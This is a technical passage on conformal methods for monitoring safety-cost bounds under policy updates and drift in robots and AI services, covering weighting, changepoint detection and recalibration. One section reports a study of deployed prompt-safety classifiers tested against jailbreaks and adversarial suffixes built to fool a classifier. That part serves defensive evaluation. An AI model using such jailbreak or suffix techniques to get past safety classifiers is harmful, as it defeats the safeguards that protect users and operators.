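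With these weights, the null hypothesis is that the environment responds to each action as it did before. Suppose the delivery robot makes one choice per episode, crossing a road fast or slowly. Fast crossings lead to a violation 13% of the time and slow ones 3%. The old policy crosses fast in 20% of episodes and the new one in 70%, so the weights are 3.5 for fast crossings and 0.375 for slow ones. The violation rate rises from 5% to 10%, but the known policy change explains the whole rise, so the weighted test is unlikely to raise an alarm. An alarm becomes likely only if something else changes, for example if pedestrians react to the faster robot and its fast crossings become more dangerous.

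A test that discounts expected changes also discounts expected harm, so the operator has to check separately whether that harm is acceptable. The weights help with this check too. The weighted share of violations among the old episodes is about 10%, so the operator can predict the higher rate before the new policy runs. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses such ratios to choose a policy whose risk stays bounded.

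### How long episodes use up the data

The weights soon become very uneven as episodes get longer. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the number of episodes if all the weights are equal, and 1 if a single episode has all the weight. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows how it shrinks when the ratios at different steps are independent and identically distributed. If the squared ratio for one step averages 1 + χ² under the old policy, the squared weight of a T-step episode averages (1 + χ²)^T. The effective sample size of n episodes is then roughly n/(1 + χ²)^T.

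Suppose the old policy chooses the faster of two speeds with a probability of 50% at each step, and an update raises this to 60%. The ratio is 1.2 for a fast step and 0.8 for a slow one, so its square averages (1.44 + 0.64)/2 = 1.04. For 1,000 old episodes, this gives:

| Steps per episode | Effective sample size | Old episodes with at least 60% fast steps | Their share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
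| 10 | 676 | 38% | 63% |
| 50 | 141 | 10% | 56% |
| 100 | 20 | 2.8% | 54% |
| 200 | 0.4 | 0.3% | 53% |

With 200 steps, about three of the 1,000 episodes hold half the weight. The formula fails here because it gives an effective sample size of 0.4, and actual weights never give one below 1. The average squared weight depends mostly on episodes with around 138 fast steps, and fewer than one old episode in ten million has that many. An operator who calculates the effective sample size from the recorded weights will therefore get a higher figure, and may not notice that the most important episodes are missing.

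A larger update has the same effect on much shorter episodes. If the probability of a fast step rises to 70%, 1,000 ten-step episodes have an effective sample size of only 227.

*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows that the precision of a weighted bound depends on the average squared weight, not the largest possible weight. The true coverage of an unweighted 95% bound computed from 1,000 old episodes has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. With the weights in the table, the standard deviation is 1.8 points for 50 steps and about 5 for 100, assuming the weights are unrelated to whether an episode exceeds the bound.

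With continuous actions, the average squared weight can be infinite, and collecting more data then helps much less. Suppose steering angles follow a normal distribution, and the update doubles its standard deviation. Under Pournaderi's conditions, the error of a weighted bound then shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of episodes. Halving the error takes about 16 times as many episodes, rather than four times as many, even for a single steering decision.

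Uneven weights also limit the evidence available to a test. An ordinary martingale with a growing reference set needed about 276 old episodes to detect a rise in violations from 5% to 10%. If the effective sample size replaces the number of episodes, the test would need around 14,000 old episodes for a robot that makes 100 choices per episode.

*Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) avoids unequal weights by discarding data. For each old decision, it draws a random action from an auxiliary policy and keeps the decision only if the two actions match. The auxiliary policy is chosen so that the remaining data look as if they came from the new policy. In the example with two speeds, this would keep half of all single decisions, but only about one in 1,000 ten-step episodes if every step had to match.

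Chen and colleagues review other ways to avoid the full product. Capping large ratios makes the estimates steadier but biased. Another method compares how often each policy visits a situation in the long run, so its weights don't grow with the length of the episode. This method works for long-run averages, but not for the probability that a whole episode exceeds a cost bound, which isn't a long-run average.

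### What survives when the weights are estimated

An operator who didn't record the old policy's action probabilities has to estimate them. Taufiq and colleagues prove that, if the estimates come from separate data, the per-episode guarantee falls by at most half the average absolute error of the weights. The true weights average 1 over old episodes, and an average error of 0.1 lowers a 95% guarantee to 90% at worst. Foffano and colleagues prove the same for episodes with many steps, but in those episodes small errors multiply from step to step. If the estimated ratio for every fast step is 1% too high, the weight of an episode with 70 fast steps rises by 35% relative to that of an episode with 40.

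*Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) proves a similar result for a method that selects promising cases from a batch. If no weight is wrong by more than a factor of 1.1, a 10% limit on the expected share of false selections becomes a 12.1% limit.

Errors in the weights break WATCH's limit on false alarms more easily, because a gambler can profit from the same error in every episode. If wrong weights move the average p-value from 0.5 to 0.525, a straight-line bet with the best stake reaches a wealth of 100 after about 1,230 episodes, even though the environment hasn't changed. Such an alarm correctly rejects WATCH's null hypothesis, which assumes that the weights are accurate, but it is false for an operator who wants to know whether the environment has changed. Prinster and colleagues leave a guarantee for approximate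 weights to future work.

The absence of an alarm doesn't confirm the weights. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) offers a test that confirms weights fixed in advance when there is enough evidence that the reweighted old inputs match the incoming ones to within a chosen tolerance.

### Actions the old policy never took

If the new policy takes an action that the old one never took, the ratio for that step has a zero in the denominator. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* states the general requirement that anything possible under the new conditions must also have been possible under the old ones. Collecting more episodes from the old policy doesn't help, because none of them would contain the action.

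A weighted test can miss these episodes. The new episode's weight is infinite, so it holds all the weight, and its p-value is just the random number θ, which provides no evidence however harmful the episode was.

When an observation's own share of the weight is so large that the prediction interval is unbounded, WATCH replaces θ with the value that makes the observation look most unusual. This safeguard pushes the martingale towards an alarm when relevant data are missing. But the p-values are then no longer uniform even if the weights are correct, so Ville's inequality doesn't cover these alarms.

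The per-episode guarantee still holds for episodes without new actions. If 5% of the new policy's episodes contain a new action, a weighted 95% bound holds for at least 95% of the others, and so for at least 90% of all episodes. The two policies' episodes have no overlap only if every new episode contains an unsupported step, although Chen and colleagues state that a single such step is enough.

Deterministic controllers, which always choose the same action in the same situation, are the hardest case because an old episode counts only if the new controller would have made every choice in it the same way. Such an episode has a weight of 1, and all others have a weight of 0.

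## Deployed safety classifiers and drifting predictors: recalibrating after an alarm

After an alarm, the operator has reason to distrust the old cost bound but doesn't yet have a new one. The operator can adjust the old data to the new conditions or collect new data. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tried the first approach on models that screen a chatbot's incoming prompts for harmful requests.

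### Detecting a change in incoming prompts

The four classifiers in the study are a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each classifier's score for a prompt is its estimated probability that the prompt is harmful. A test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, most of them harmful. The new prompts included paraphrased harmful requests, known jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) and requests with a computer-generated suffix designed to fool DeBERTa.

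The main detector keeps the latest 100 or 200 scores. For every score x, it compares the share of recent scores at or below x with the share in a fixed reference set, and it raises an alarm if the largest difference passes a threshold. The detector isn't a martingale, so Ville's inequality doesn't limit its false alarms. Leong instead set the threshold by running the detector on 50 streams without a change.

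All 800 test streams eventually raised an alarm. In 694 of them, the alarm came after the change and a paired stream without a change raised no alarm. The average delay in these cases was about 40 prompts with the shorter window and 46 with the longer one. False-alarm rates ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier. When harmless prompts came from a wider mix of sources, including code and creative writing, DeBERTa's rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the same mix brought it down to 2.6%.

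Leong also tried a conformal test martingale that ranks every score against the same 500 reference scores. For each classifier, it raised false alarms in at most 1% of 200 unchanged streams. Leong acknowledges that the false-alarm limit has only empirical support when the reference set is reused. The check was also easier than real monitoring, because the unchanged streams were random draws from the same 500 scores. The reference set therefore had none of the sampling error that can normally cause false alarms.

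### Recalibrating without new labels

To express uncertainty, the system returns a set of labels for each prompt: "harmless", "harmful", both or neither. Coverage is the share of prompts whose true label is in the set, and the target was 90%. After an alarm, the method, much as WATCH does, reweights 300 old labelled prompts to resemble the new ones, so nobody has to label new prompts. The table shows coverage before the change, after it without reweighting, and after it with reweighting.

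| Classifier | Before | Jailbreaks | Paraphrases | Suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 82.5% → 98.5% | 39.5% → 78.5% | 58.5% → 60.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 79% → 81% | 36.5% → 37% | 90% → 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 54% → 56% | 17.5% → 19% | 63% → 73% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 69% → 76.5% | 19% → 19.5% | 47% → 53% |

Reweighting made a large difference only for DeBERTa, and only on two of the three changes. The weights come from a second model that learns to distinguish old prompts from new ones by the classifier's internal features. With hundreds or thousands of features and only a few hundred prompts, this model separated the two groups perfectly for the other three classifiers. Every old prompt then received the minimum weight of 0.1, so reweighting changed almost nothing. The effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which would normally be ideal, but here it resulted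 from all the weights being stuck at the minimum.

Compressing the features to 32 numbers raised coverage on jailbreaks to 88.5% for Llama Guard and 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the weights collapsed again. Leong didn't test whether compression restores coverage on the other changes.

Even the successful cases have no guarantee. The old labelled prompts were all harmless and the ones after the change were all harmful, so the old data contained no examples of the errors that mattered. DeBERTa may also have reached 98.5% coverage by often giving sets that contain both labels. Such a set always includes the right label but is useless for screening, and Leong didn't measure how often this happened. The study also tested the alarm and the recalibration separately, so it doesn't show how well they work together.

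### Fresh data from a fixed policy

Collecting new data avoids the need for weights. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, compared new and old calibration data in a question-answering service where a language model answers from retrieved documents. The service returns a set of possible answers that should omit the right one at most 10% of the time. When a smaller model replaced the original, a threshold computed from the old model's scores gave a miss rate of 16.4%. Thresholds computed from 100 fresh questions, scored by the new model, gave an average miss rate of 9.9%, or 10/101, the exact value that the split conformal method gives for 100 scores.

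For a learning policy, a valid recalibration has five steps:

1. Stop updating, and choose the policy that will run from now on.
2. Decide how many fresh episodes to collect, n, and the accepted probability α of exceeding the bound.
3. Run n new episodes with the chosen policy.
4. Set the bound at the k-th smallest of their costs, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. Keep the policy fixed for as long as the bound is in use.

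Suppose the operator freezes the policy after an alarm and collects fresh costs. If the environment also stays the same, which freezing the policy can't ensure, the fresh costs and the next one are exchangeable, whatever happened before the alarm. The original three-line proof then applies again, even if the alarm was false.

Dubey and Huo show that using the same data to choose the best of several candidate systems and then calibrate it pushes the miss rate above its target. Repeating a calibration because the result was disappointing has a similar effect. If an operator computes a 95% bound from 19 episodes, computes another from 19 new episodes and keeps the lower of the two, average coverage falls to 92.6%.

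### How many fresh episodes

A 95% bound requires at least 19 fresh episodes, because with fewer, k is larger than n. With 19, the bound is the largest cost, and the next episode's cost stays below it with probability exactly 95% if there are no ties. This probability is an average over possible sets of 19 episodes, so the coverage of a particular bound can be much lower.

For continuous costs, this realised coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, whatever the distribution of the costs. Dubey and Huo use this result to calculate a high-confidence limit on the miss rate. For a 95% cost bound, it gives:

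| Fresh episodes | Cost used as the bound | Standard deviation of coverage | Exceedance rate in the worst 5% of calibrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Largest | 4.8 points | Above 14.6% |
| 99 | 5th largest | 2.2 points | Above 9.0% |
| 200 | 10th largest | 1.5 points | Above 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 50th largest | 0.7 points | Above 6.2% |

An operator who wants to be 95% confident that the exceedance rate is at most 5% can use the largest of 59 costs as the bound. If the true rate above some level is 5%, the chance that all 59 costs stay below that level is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. When costs are yes/no, a bound on the next cost can only be 0 or 1, so the operator can bound the violation rate instead. If none of 59 fresh episodes is a violation, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%.

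The operator can compute a first bound after 19 episodes, without waiting for all 200, and recompute it after each further episode. Each bound has the 95% guarantee because the schedule doesn't depend on the costs, and the bounds become more precise as fresh data accumulate.

### Why the episodes behind the alarm don't count

Some of the episodes just before the alarm may predate the change, so using them to save time can set the new bound too low. Suppose costs are exponential and their mean has risen from 1 to 1.5, so the correct new bound is about 4.5. If half of the episodes used predate the change, the computed bound is about 3.8, and 7.8% of new episodes exceed it.

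Even if all the recent episodes come from one distribution, the ones before the alarm aren't a representative sample, because the alarm goes off when recent ranks are extreme. For example, suppose nothing has changed, but a run of eight costs below the median triggers a false alarm. The operator recalibrates on the last 19 costs, which include these eight. The largest of the 19 is almost always one of the other eleven, so it covers the next cost with probability about 11/12, or 91.7%.

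If the eight costs are all above the median instead, coverage is 96.5%, and the bound is higher than necessary. A gambler who bets only on rising costs will therefore mostly make the bound too high, which is the safer error. But the size of the error depends on the betting rule, the delay and the unknown cost distributions, so the operator can't subtract it. Recalibrating on episodes that start after the alarm avoids this problem.

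### Estimating when the change happened

The recorded costs contain information about when the distribution changed, which the alarm doesn't show. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Conformal changepoint localization*, test every possible changepoint in a finished record. For each candidate, they compute p-values by ranking the observations before it among themselves, and separately ranking those after it. If the candidate is right, both sets of p-values should look uniform. The candidates that pass form a confidence set, which contains the true changepoint with probability at least 95%.

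In a sequence of 1,000 handwritten digits that changed from threes to sevens after the 400th, the set ran from 371 to 432. A drop in the share of positive film reviews from 60% to 40% was subtler and harder to locate, and the set ran from 249 to 583.

*Conformal changepoint localization* (Hore and Ramdas, 2026) obtains narrower sets by reshuffling the data on each side of a candidate changepoint and checking whether the original order looks unusual. It also proves that its framework includes every valid method that makes no assumption about the two distributions. *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2025) analyses the width of the earlier method's sets.

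These methods require a sample size fixed in advance and a real change. An alarm violates the first condition because the data determine when the record ends. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) solves this problem. To identify episodes safely past the change, it tests each episode t as a candidate for the first changed one. A conformal test martingale runs backwards from episode t − 1 to the start. If t is right, all these episodes come from before the change and are exchangeable, so the martingale's wealth is unlikely to grow. If the change came earlier, the martingale goes through episodes from after the change first and then those from before it, so its wealth tends to grow.

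They discard t if wealth exceeds 1/(βr), where r is the probability that the alarm would not have gone off before t if nothing had changed. The factor r corrects for the data-dependent stopping time:

1. By Ville's inequality, the probability of discarding the true t is at most βr.
2. The probability that no alarm comes before the change is r, because nothing has changed until then.
3. Among runs where the alarm comes after the change, the probability of discarding the true t is therefore at most βr/r = β.

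With β = 5%, the operator can be 95% confident that all episodes after the last remaining candidate are post-change, if the alarm was correct. If the alarm rule has a false-alarm probability of 1%, r is at least 0.99 and hardly affects the threshold. For other rules based on conformal p-values, the operator can estimate r by simulation. An earlier method in Saha and Ramdas (2025), *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, required more knowledge of the possible distributions.

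No such guarantee is possible for rules that limit only the average run length, unless we condition on the alarm being correct. If the change comes late enough, such a rule will almost certainly raise a false alarm first, while the true changepoint is still in the future.

Saha and Ramdas suggest using the identified post-change data for recalibration. This is reasonable for a provisional bound, but their theorem applies to the location of the change, not to the coverage of a bound computed from those episodes. Their argument against the older methods also applies here, because the episodes after the change are no longer exchangeable conditional on the time of the alarm. There may also be too few episodes. If the alarm comes 33 episodes after the change and the confidence set extends over the first 20, only 13 remain, which isn't enough for a 95% bound.

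Localization is more useful for finding the cause. If the policy updated after episodes 350 and 400, a changepoint set covering episodes 371 to 432 points to the second update, although the surroundings could have changed at the same time. With gradual drift, there is no single changepoint to find.

### A calibration set that renews itself

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, automate detection and recalibration. Their method, DriftOCP, divides the stream into rounds of 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on. In terms of safety costs, it works as follows:

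1. Keep the bound fixed during a round.
2. After each episode, look at every stretch that started within the round and ends now. Raise an alarm if the number of costs above the bound differs from the expected number by more than σ times the square root of the stretch's length.
3. If a round ends without an alarm, compute the next bound from that round's costs alone.
4. After an alarm, start again with a round of 3, using the old bound until that round is over.

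The calibration data are always recent, and the new bounds don't use the episodes that triggered the alarm. But the first bounds after an alarm fall short of the target coverage. With a target of 95% and no further change, the first bound is the largest of three costs, which is used for nine episodes and covers 75% of them on average. The next bound is used for 27 episodes and covers 90% on average, and the one after that is used for 81 and covers 92.9%. Coverage approaches 95% only gradually because the method uses an ordinary quantile, without the small upward correction of the split conformal rule.

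Liang and colleagues measure performance by regret. For each episode, they take the absolute difference between 95% and the probability, given the past data, that the cost stays below the bound. Regret is the expected sum of these differences over T episodes. Up to logarithmic factors, DriftOCP's regret is at most of order

- √((N + 1)T) if the cost distribution changes abruptly N times;
- √T + V^(1/3) × T^(2/3) if it drifts smoothly.

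V is the total drift, the sum of the changes in the cost distribution from each episode to the next. Each change is the largest difference, over all x, between the old and new probabilities that a cost is at most x. They also prove that no method of this kind can do better in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

A limit on regret doesn't guarantee coverage in any particular episode. With one change in 10,000 episodes, the limit is √(2 × 10,000), or about 141, ignoring constants and logarithms, so average coverage can be off by roughly 1.4 percentage points. But the same total allows nearly 150 episodes in a row to exceed the bound if coverage is perfect the rest of the time. Those episodes would probably come right after the change, when the operator most needs the bound.

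Regret is still a stricter criterion than the long-run coverage rate that many online methods control. An operator could achieve 95% long-run coverage with an infinite bound in 95% of episodes and an impossibly low one in the rest. Every episode's coverage would then be wrong, and regret would grow in proportion to T.

DriftOCP's alarm is also slow. The theorem sets σ to 24√(ln 4τ) for a round that starts at episode τ, which is 78 at episode 10,000. With a 90% bound, the alarm would then take more than 7,500 episodes even if every episode exceeded the bound. With the σ = 4 that Liang and colleagues used in their simulations, 20 exceedances in a row are enough, but if the exceedance rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the alarm takes about 1,600 episodes. The method adapted quickly in the simulations, but the changes there were much larger, including a fourfold rise in the noise. The theory also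 assumes independent data, which a learning policy generally doesn't produce.

### Episodes without a valid bound

Even with perfect recalibration, the guarantee does not hold between the changepoint and the alarm, or between the alarm and the new bound. In the example with exponential costs, the best possible bet takes about 49 episodes to detect the rise in the mean from 1 to 1.5. About seven of these episodes exceed the old bound, compared with two or three expected without the change. If the operator then keeps using the old bound while collecting 200 fresh episodes, another 27 exceed it. Setting a first new bound after 19 episodes cuts this to about three, although some later episodes will exceed the new bound too.

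The operator doesn't know about the first gap while it lasts. In the second gap, the operator can take precautions, but these may spoil the calibration. If a supervisor stops the robot whenever it gets too close to a pedestrian, or the robot drives more slowly during calibration, the recorded costs will be lower than in normal operation. Fresh episodes from a simulator or test track can also spoil the calibration unless costs there follow the same distribution as in deployment.

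A question-answering service can avoid most of the second gap when it plans a model change, because the old model can keep answering while the new one scores the same questions. In one experiment by Dubey and Huo, taking calibration questions from normal traffic cut the number of extra labels for 20 changes from 21,000 to 1,000. A robot operator can't do this, because only one policy can drive each episode.

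### What silence leaves open

After recalibration, the operator needs a new test, and its silence may look like confirmation that the bound holds. Coverage after a change is at least

95% − TV

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. The next cost staying below the bound is one such event, so its probability can't fall by more than TV. A small enough change is therefore harmless, but a silent test doesn't prove that the change was small.

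If costs are normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising the mean by 0.2 shifts the distribution by 8 percentage points in total variation (TV). The actual coverage of an accurate 95% bound falls by only 2.4 points, to 92.6%. But by Kuang and Xia's limit, a test with 100 old episodes and a 1% false-alarm probability has at most a 37% chance of ever detecting this shift. So even if the test never raises an alarm, costs could be permanently exceeding the bound about 1.5 times as often as the operator intended.

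Dubey and Huo monitor the miss rate directly, but their test can also fail to detect a miss rate above the target. Its bets compare misses with the allowance, a high-confidence upper limit on the miss rate from the calibration data. In the model swap, the target was 10% but the allowance was 17.5%, because 100 questions weren't enough to establish a smaller limit at the chosen confidence. Any miss rate between these values may persist without an alarm.

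Testing for misses avoids alarms about harmless changes. When Dubey and Huo changed the scores without changing any misses, their test raised an alarm in 0.3% of streams, while a conformal test martingale raised one in 14% to 97%, depending on the change. When the miss rate rose from the allowed 10% to 12.3%, their test detected the rise within 5,000 questions in 60% of streams, and the martingale did so in 34%.

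To support a claim that the bound still holds, the operator has to count the episodes that exceed it. If 10 of the next 200 do, the exceedance rate is at most 8.3% with 95% confidence, provided that the operator chose the number 200 in advance and the rate stayed constant. This count supports the claim but falls well short of proving a rate of 5%.

Starting a new martingale after each alarm also adds a new risk of a false alarm. With a threshold of 100, that risk is at most 1% per test, so the probability of at least one false alarm over ten tests can be as high as 10% unless the operator raises the thresholds.

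### When updates come too often

A 95% bound needs 19 episodes under an unchanged policy before it can cover the twentieth. A 90% bound needs nine, and a 99% bound needs 99. If the policy changes every 19 episodes or more often, and each update may change the costs, fresh data never yield a usable 95% bound.

With less frequent updates, the bound applies to the episodes that remain after detection and calibration. The table shows the share of these episodes if every update changes the costs. Its two alarm delays are those calculated for the delivery robot, whose violation rate rose from 5% to 20% or to 10%.

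| Episodes between updates | 19 fresh episodes after every update | 200 fresh episodes after every update | Alarm after 33 episodes, then 200 fresh ones | Alarm after 223 episodes, then 200 fresh ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81% | None | None | None |
| 500 | 96% | 60% | 53% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 80% | 77% | 58% |
| 5,000 | 99.6% | 96% | 95% | 92% |

An operator who knows when the updates happen should therefore recalibrate after each one without waiting for an alarm. The test is then mainly useful for detecting unplanned changes, such as new traffic on the route.

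Frequent updates can also prevent a test from accumulating evidence. Dubey and Huo simulated a system that changed every 100 questions and whose miss rate exceeded its allowance by 4 points. Tests that restarted at every change and divided a fixed false-alarm budget among the restarts detected the excess in at most 4.5% of streams. A single test that kept its wealth across changes detected it in 99.9%. The operator can combine evidence from different versions of the system because each bet is fair under the allowance in force at the time.

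Adding older episodes to the calibration set doesn't remove the limit on update frequency. If the distribution changes every m episodes, the regret theorem of Liang and colleagues implies a worst-case average coverage error of order 1/√m for any method of the kind they study. The constant is unknown, but halving this error requires updating a quarter as often.

Under continual learning, the operator must trade a bound's precision against how current it is. Suppose costs are exponentially distributed, their mean grows by 1% per episode, and the operator recomputes the 95% bound before every episode. A bound computed from the latest 200 costs is so outdated that 22% of episodes exceed it. With the latest 19 costs, only 6.4% of episodes exceed the bound on average, but a bound from so few costs is imprecise even without drift.

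If a policy learns after every episode, each episode comes from a different version. A bound then stays useful only if the operator knows from another source how much each update can change the costs. If each update changes the cost distribution by at most 0.1 points in total variation (TV), 20 updates reduce coverage by at most 2 points, and the operator can allow for that loss in advance.

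## Robots with repeated policy updates: widening the bound in advance

An operator who knows how much a policy change can alter costs can widen the bound before deploying the update. For the delivery robot, detecting a higher violation rate took 33 or 223 episodes even with the best bet, and recalibration took at least 19 more. A bound widened in advance covers the first episode after the update if the operator's assumptions about the change are right.

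Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues developed such a rule for their car and pedestrian. In each round, the car drives many times under one fixed plan, a sequence of control inputs such as velocities. The score of each run is the largest distance between the pedestrian's actual and predicted positions. As before, a quantile of these scores sets the radius of the zone that the car avoids.

### From the old quantile to the new radius

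Let q be the quantile from the latest round. The rule is

new radius = q + β × size of the policy change

The size of the policy change is the largest difference between the old and new control inputs at any time step. The constant β is the sensitivity, the furthest that a policy change of one unit can move the pedestrian. The derivation compares two versions of the same run:

1. Imagine that the same pedestrian, with the same intentions and the same random influences, meets the car once under each plan. By the definition of β, the two paths are never further apart than β times the policy change.
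2. The predicted path is the same in both versions. The score under the new plan can therefore exceed the score under the old one by at most the same amount.
3. If at least 90% of runs under the old plan score q or less, at least 90% of runs under the new plan score at most q plus that amount.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues choose a slightly higher q than the split conformal method would, to be 95% confident that the 90% in step 3 holds. With 1,000 runs, they use the 939th smallest score instead of the 901st.

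The rule is circular, because the new plan depends on the new radius. They get around this by also bounding how much the plan changes per metre of radius. Multiplying that bound by β gives κ, the most that a score can rise when the radius changes by one metre. The new radius then has to satisfy

new radius ≥ q + κ × |new radius − old radius|

If κ is below 1, the smallest solution is

- (q + κ × old radius)/(1 + κ) when q is at most the old radius
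- (q − κ × old radius)/(1 − κ) when q is larger

### One update with numbers

In a simulation with drones, the first radius was 8 m, the measured quantile was 1.31 m and κ was 0.6. The new radius was therefore

(1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 m

This cuts the radius by 4.18 m, which could raise the scores by up to 0.6 × 4.18 = 2.51 m. Adding that to the quantile of 1.31 m gives the new radius of 3.82 m. Plain recalibration would have set the radius to 1.31 m, but the rule adds the 2.51 m in case the other drones react to the bolder flight. If the quantile stayed at 1.31 m, the next two radii would be 2.25 m and 1.66 m, so the extra margin shrinks toward zero as the policy settles.

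The correction is larger when the radius has to grow. If the old radius is 1 m and the measured quantile is 1.2 m, the new radius is 1.5 m, because enlarging the zone also changes the policy. If κ is 1 or more, no radius satisfies the inequality when the measured quantile exceeds the old radius.

### What the simulations tested

In the car simulation, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deliberately used predictions that didn't account for pedestrians moving away from the car. With the widening rule, the radius shrank and settled near 0.78, and at least 90% of pedestrians stayed within it throughout. When they recalibrated every round without the widening, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius had stabilised. Two rules that kept the first quantile had a radius of about 0.54 and also ended up with almost no coverage. A pedestrian can leave the predicted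 zone without being hit, especially when the simulated pedestrians always step away from the car.

The drone simulation, in which one drone flew among five others, is weaker evidence for the rule because every rule compared, including those without widening, was safe in 100% of test runs. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other drones' training, which had taught them to avoid collisions, so they hardly reacted to the policy changes. The first drone's radius fell from 8 m to about 1 m within five rounds while its progress towards the goal improved. However, κ was above 1/3, and the proof that the radius converges only covers values below that.

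### Controllers with an imperfect model of the robot

The same team's *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* applies the rule to controllers that respond continuously to the robot's state. A barrier controller keeps the robot inside a safe region, and a Lyapunov controller steers it to a target state. Both rely on a model of how the robot moves. The score is the model's largest error during a run, and the controller leaves a margin for errors of that size.

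The paper includes a simple system in which a correctly calibrated margin causes the failure. The model has the direction of control wrong, so an input that it predicts will raise the state lowers it. A constant input of −0.3 happens to keep the system safe, and model errors under that input give a 90% margin of 1.34. A barrier controller with this margin pushes in the direction the model treats as safe. The model error under this controller is at least 1.68 from the start, and every run leaves the safe region. Widening the margin in advance couldn't fix this controller, because each unit added to the margin adds at least two units to the error.

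The guarantee is conditional on the calibration runs. With 95% confidence over the draw of those runs, at least 90% of runs under the next policy stay safe. This also requires that

- all runs start from states drawn independently from one fixed distribution;
- the sensitivity bound is correct;
- the robot always has a permitted control input that satisfies the safety condition with the wider margin.

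In one experiment, a simulated robot crossed a maze of 17 obstacles. After 20 rounds, the results were:

| Margin | Size | Runs with errors inside the margin | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated once | 2.25 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrated every round | 2.34 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrated and widened | 2.38 | 99.8% | 100% |

Only the widened margin met the 90% target for model errors. Without any margin, about a quarter of runs were safe, so a margin mattered a great deal, but widening it prevented no further collisions. The controller plans for errors that push the robot straight at an obstacle, and most errors don't. On an inverted pendulum, the three margins differed by at most 0.002 and all runs were stable.

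*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the rule to teams of robots, with a separate margin and sensitivity for each robot type. Robots on the same mission influence one another, so their scores aren't independent. The method therefore computes one score per mission and robot type, which can allow, for example, one robot in five to exceed its bound. It also needs less calibration data because it picks the quantile with an exact binomial calculation. For a 95% bound with 95% confidence, 59 missions are enough, whereas Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' formula requires 600 runs.

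### Capping the departure from a safe policy

Instead of widening the bound to fit the new policy, an operator can restrain the policy to fit the bound. *Conformal Policy Control* starts from a safe policy whose average risk is acceptable and a new policy that performs better but may be dangerous. It gives each action a probability proportional to the smaller of

- its probability under the new policy
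- c times its probability under the safe policy

The cap c sets how far the robot may depart from the safe policy. For the road-crossing robot, with violations in 13% of fast crossings and 3% of slow ones, the smallest cap below gives the safe policy and the largest gives the new one:

| Cap c | Fast crossings | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 40% | 7% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 8% |
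| 3.5 | 70% | 10% |

An operator who accepts 8% would choose a cap of 1.5. The true violation rates are unknown, so the method estimates the risk at each cap by reweighting the safe policy's episodes with likelihood ratios, as in a weighted conformal test. It also assumes that the next episode will be a violation and gives it the largest possible weight. If 1,000 old episodes match the true rates exactly, this precaution raises the estimate at a cap of 1.5 from 8.0% to 8.2%. The operator then has to lower the cap to about 1.37, which allows 48% fast crossings.

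The search starts at the smallest cap and stops before the first one whose estimated risk is too high. Taking the largest cap with an acceptable estimated risk would favour caps whose risk was underestimated by chance.

The researchers prove that average risk exceeds the target by at most an amount that depends on how stable the chosen cap is. For yes/no losses and a target of 8%, if replacing one calibration episode changes the cap by 1% on average, average risk is at most 8.9%. The proof requires exact weights, which take too much computation after many updates. In practice the method treats all past policies as one mixture, an approximation the theorem doesn't cover.

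Two of the three main experiments used the cap. In the first, a model chose which records to label in three datasets, including one on robot arm movements. The cap kept forbidden choices near the 20% target while the model's error fell, and in some cases it ended lower than without a cap.

In the second, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the problem's rules. The cap kept this share near the chosen limit, and moderate limits slightly improved the best results because the model wasted fewer trials. However, these moderate limits allowed more than 60% of proposals to be invalid, which is far looser than a safety limit for a robot would be.

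The third experiment filtered false claims out of a language model's medical answers. It controlled a filtering threshold, not a policy, so it tested a related method.

### From average risk to the risk of one deployment

As with a conformal bound, a guarantee on average risk can hold even when one deployment is dangerous. For example, if nine operators get a policy with a 4% violation rate and a tenth gets one with a 14% rate, the average risk is 5%.

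Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, aim to limit the probability that the deployed policy's own risk exceeds the target. Their method estimates the risk of every candidate policy and adds a safety margin. The margin is set so that, with a probability of 95% for example, no candidate's true risk exceeds its estimate by more than the margin. With a target of 5% and a margin of 0.8 points, candidates with estimated risks of 3% and 4% qualify, but one with an estimated risk of 4.5% doesn't. The margin has to cover all the candidates at once because the operator chooses among them after seeing the estimates.

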